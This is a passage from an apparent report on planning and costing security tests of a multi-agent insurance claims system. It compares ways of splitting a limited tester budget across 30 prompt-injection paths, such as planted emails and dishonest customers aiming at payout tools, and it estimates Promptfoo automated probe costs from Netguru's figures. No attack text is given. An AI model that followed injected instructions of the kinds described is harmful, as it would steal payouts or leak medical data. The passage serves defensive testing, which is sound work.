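Suppose the insurer's budget covers only 65 hours for version C. The fixed work takes 40 hours, which leaves 25 for testing paths. At three hours per path, the testers can finish eight, with an hour left over. Halving the budget therefore cuts the number of paths tested by almost three quarters.

One option is for testers to work breadth-first, dividing the 25 hours evenly among the 30 paths. This gives them 50 minutes per path, which is long enough to try a standard attack and perhaps one variation, but not to develop a new attack if those fail.

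Working depth-first, they choose eight paths and spend the full three hours on each. Version C has eight direct paths to the tools that change data, four from the stranger's email and four from the dishonest customer. An insurer mainly worried about stolen payouts might accept testing only those eight, but it would learn nothing about hostile scripts, leaked medical reports or text that one user plants for another.

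In a staged test, every path gets 20 minutes first, which takes 10 hours. The remaining 15 hours are enough to bring five paths up to the full three hours. The software company Netguru recommends a similar approach for automated tests in its *AI Security Testing Costs Overview*, running a few cases in each category and then more in the categories that score worst. It warns that small first samples can miss weaknesses and raise false alarms.

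A simple example shows when each approach does best. In it, six of the 30 paths have a weakness. Testers find an easy weakness within 20 minutes and a hard one only after three hours, and they choose paths for deeper work at random. The table gives the average number of weaknesses they would find.

| Weak paths | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six easy | 6 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Two easy, four hard | 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
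| Six hard | 0 | 1.6 | 1 |

In the mixed case, the first round of the staged test finds both easy weaknesses. Four of the other 28 paths are weak, and the testers then examine five of the 28, finding another 0.7 weaknesses on average. They should find more if the first round gives useful hints about where to look.

Staging is the worse choice when tests take a long time to show results. If it takes an hour just to get a planted email into the index and back out through a search, 20 minutes on each email path will reveal almost nothing. In that case, the testers should group those ten paths and set up the email route once.

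The table also counts every weakness equally, which an insurer wouldn't. One reasonable plan for version C is to reserve three hours for each of the two direct paths to the payout tool, whatever the first round finds. A 20-minute round on the other 28 paths then takes a little over nine hours, which leaves enough time to bring three of them up to full depth. The report should list the 25 paths that got only 20 minutes.

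### What automated attempts cost

Automated attempts are cheap enough to seem like a way to cover the paths a small budget leaves out. Netguru estimated the cost of running them against Omega, its own sales agent, which handles multi-step tasks and connects to outside services. The company used Promptfoo, an open-source program that writes hostile prompts, sends them to the target and has a language model judge the answers. Promptfoo groups its tests into plugins, each aimed at one kind of weakness, and into sets that match published frameworks.

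With the full configuration, the 19-plugin NIST set made 7,980 attempts, which Promptfoo calls probes, in an hour and 40 minutes. Netguru put the cost at about $400. With five test cases per plugin and three attack strategies, it made 1,615 probes in 21 minutes for about $80. The largest set, with 59 plugins, made 24,780 probes and cost about $1,239.

Netguru estimated these costs by assuming that each probe uses 5,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) at $10 per million tokens, or five cents a probe. Its published commands also turn on a setting called OMEGA_MOCK_SERVICES. The name suggests that at least some outside services were simulated, so a test with real tools might cost more.

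Netguru didn't report what the reduced run missed or how many findings either run produced. It names only general drawbacks, including lower statistical confidence and more manual review. The number of probes gives a rough idea of the loss, since the full run made 420 per plugin and the reduced run 85. If one probe in a hundred would expose a weakness, and the probes were independent, the full run would have a 99% chance of finding it and the reduced run 57%. Whether Omega had any such weaknesses is unknown. Netguru also points out that the full configuration follows Promptfoo's recommended minimum settings, which nobody has independently validated.

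Netguru's rate of five cents per attempt gives a first estimate for version C. Catching an attack that works 1% of the time takes 299 attempts per path, so testing all 30 paths takes 8,970 attempts and costs about $450. The 130 hours of human work cost between $19,500 and $48,750 at Synack's rates of $1,200 to $3,000 a day. The attempts add only 1% to 2% to that, so cutting them to save money would make little sense. The $320 difference between Netguru's two NIST runs would pay for about two hours of a tester's time at Synack's lowest rate.

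The missing hours are still needed, even though the price of attempts is low. Before a program can make 299 attempts on an email path, a person has to set up the mailbox, write a check for the changed account number and automate the reset to the original state. If someone instead spent one minute restoring the records by hand after each attempt, the resets for 8,970 attempts would take about 150 hours, more than the whole budget for version C. Reviewing results takes time too. A judge that wrongly reports success in 1% of attempts would produce about 90 false findings, and at five minutes each, dismissing them would take a tester seven and a half hours.

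Machine costs could exceed human costs if each attempt used far more text. At the lower day rate, the two are equal when an attempt costs $2.17, or about 217,000 tokens at Netguru's price. That is 43 times Netguru's assumption, but version C would reach it if its orchestrator and three agents each processed about 54,000 tokens, which could happen if every agent read a long claim file several times. The insurer can check by running ten complete attempts and reviewing the bill before it agrees to thousands of attempts.

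More demanding targets have a similar effect. Testing against an attacker with 100 tries takes 6,000 clean attempts per path, or 180,000 for all 30 paths. At five cents each, these attempts cost $9,000, still less than the testers' time. If each attempt were a long conversation that used ten times as many tokens, they would cost $90,000. Automated searches for new jailbreaks on OpenAI's scale are far outside this budget.

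Repeating a test through the year also changes the comparison, because the setup is already paid for and the program can run with little supervision. Running the full NIST set every week would cost an insurer about $21,000 a year at Netguru's rate, compared with about $4,200 for the reduced set. The insurer could therefore run the reduced set weekly to catch obvious failures and keep the full set for when the model, prompt or tools change.
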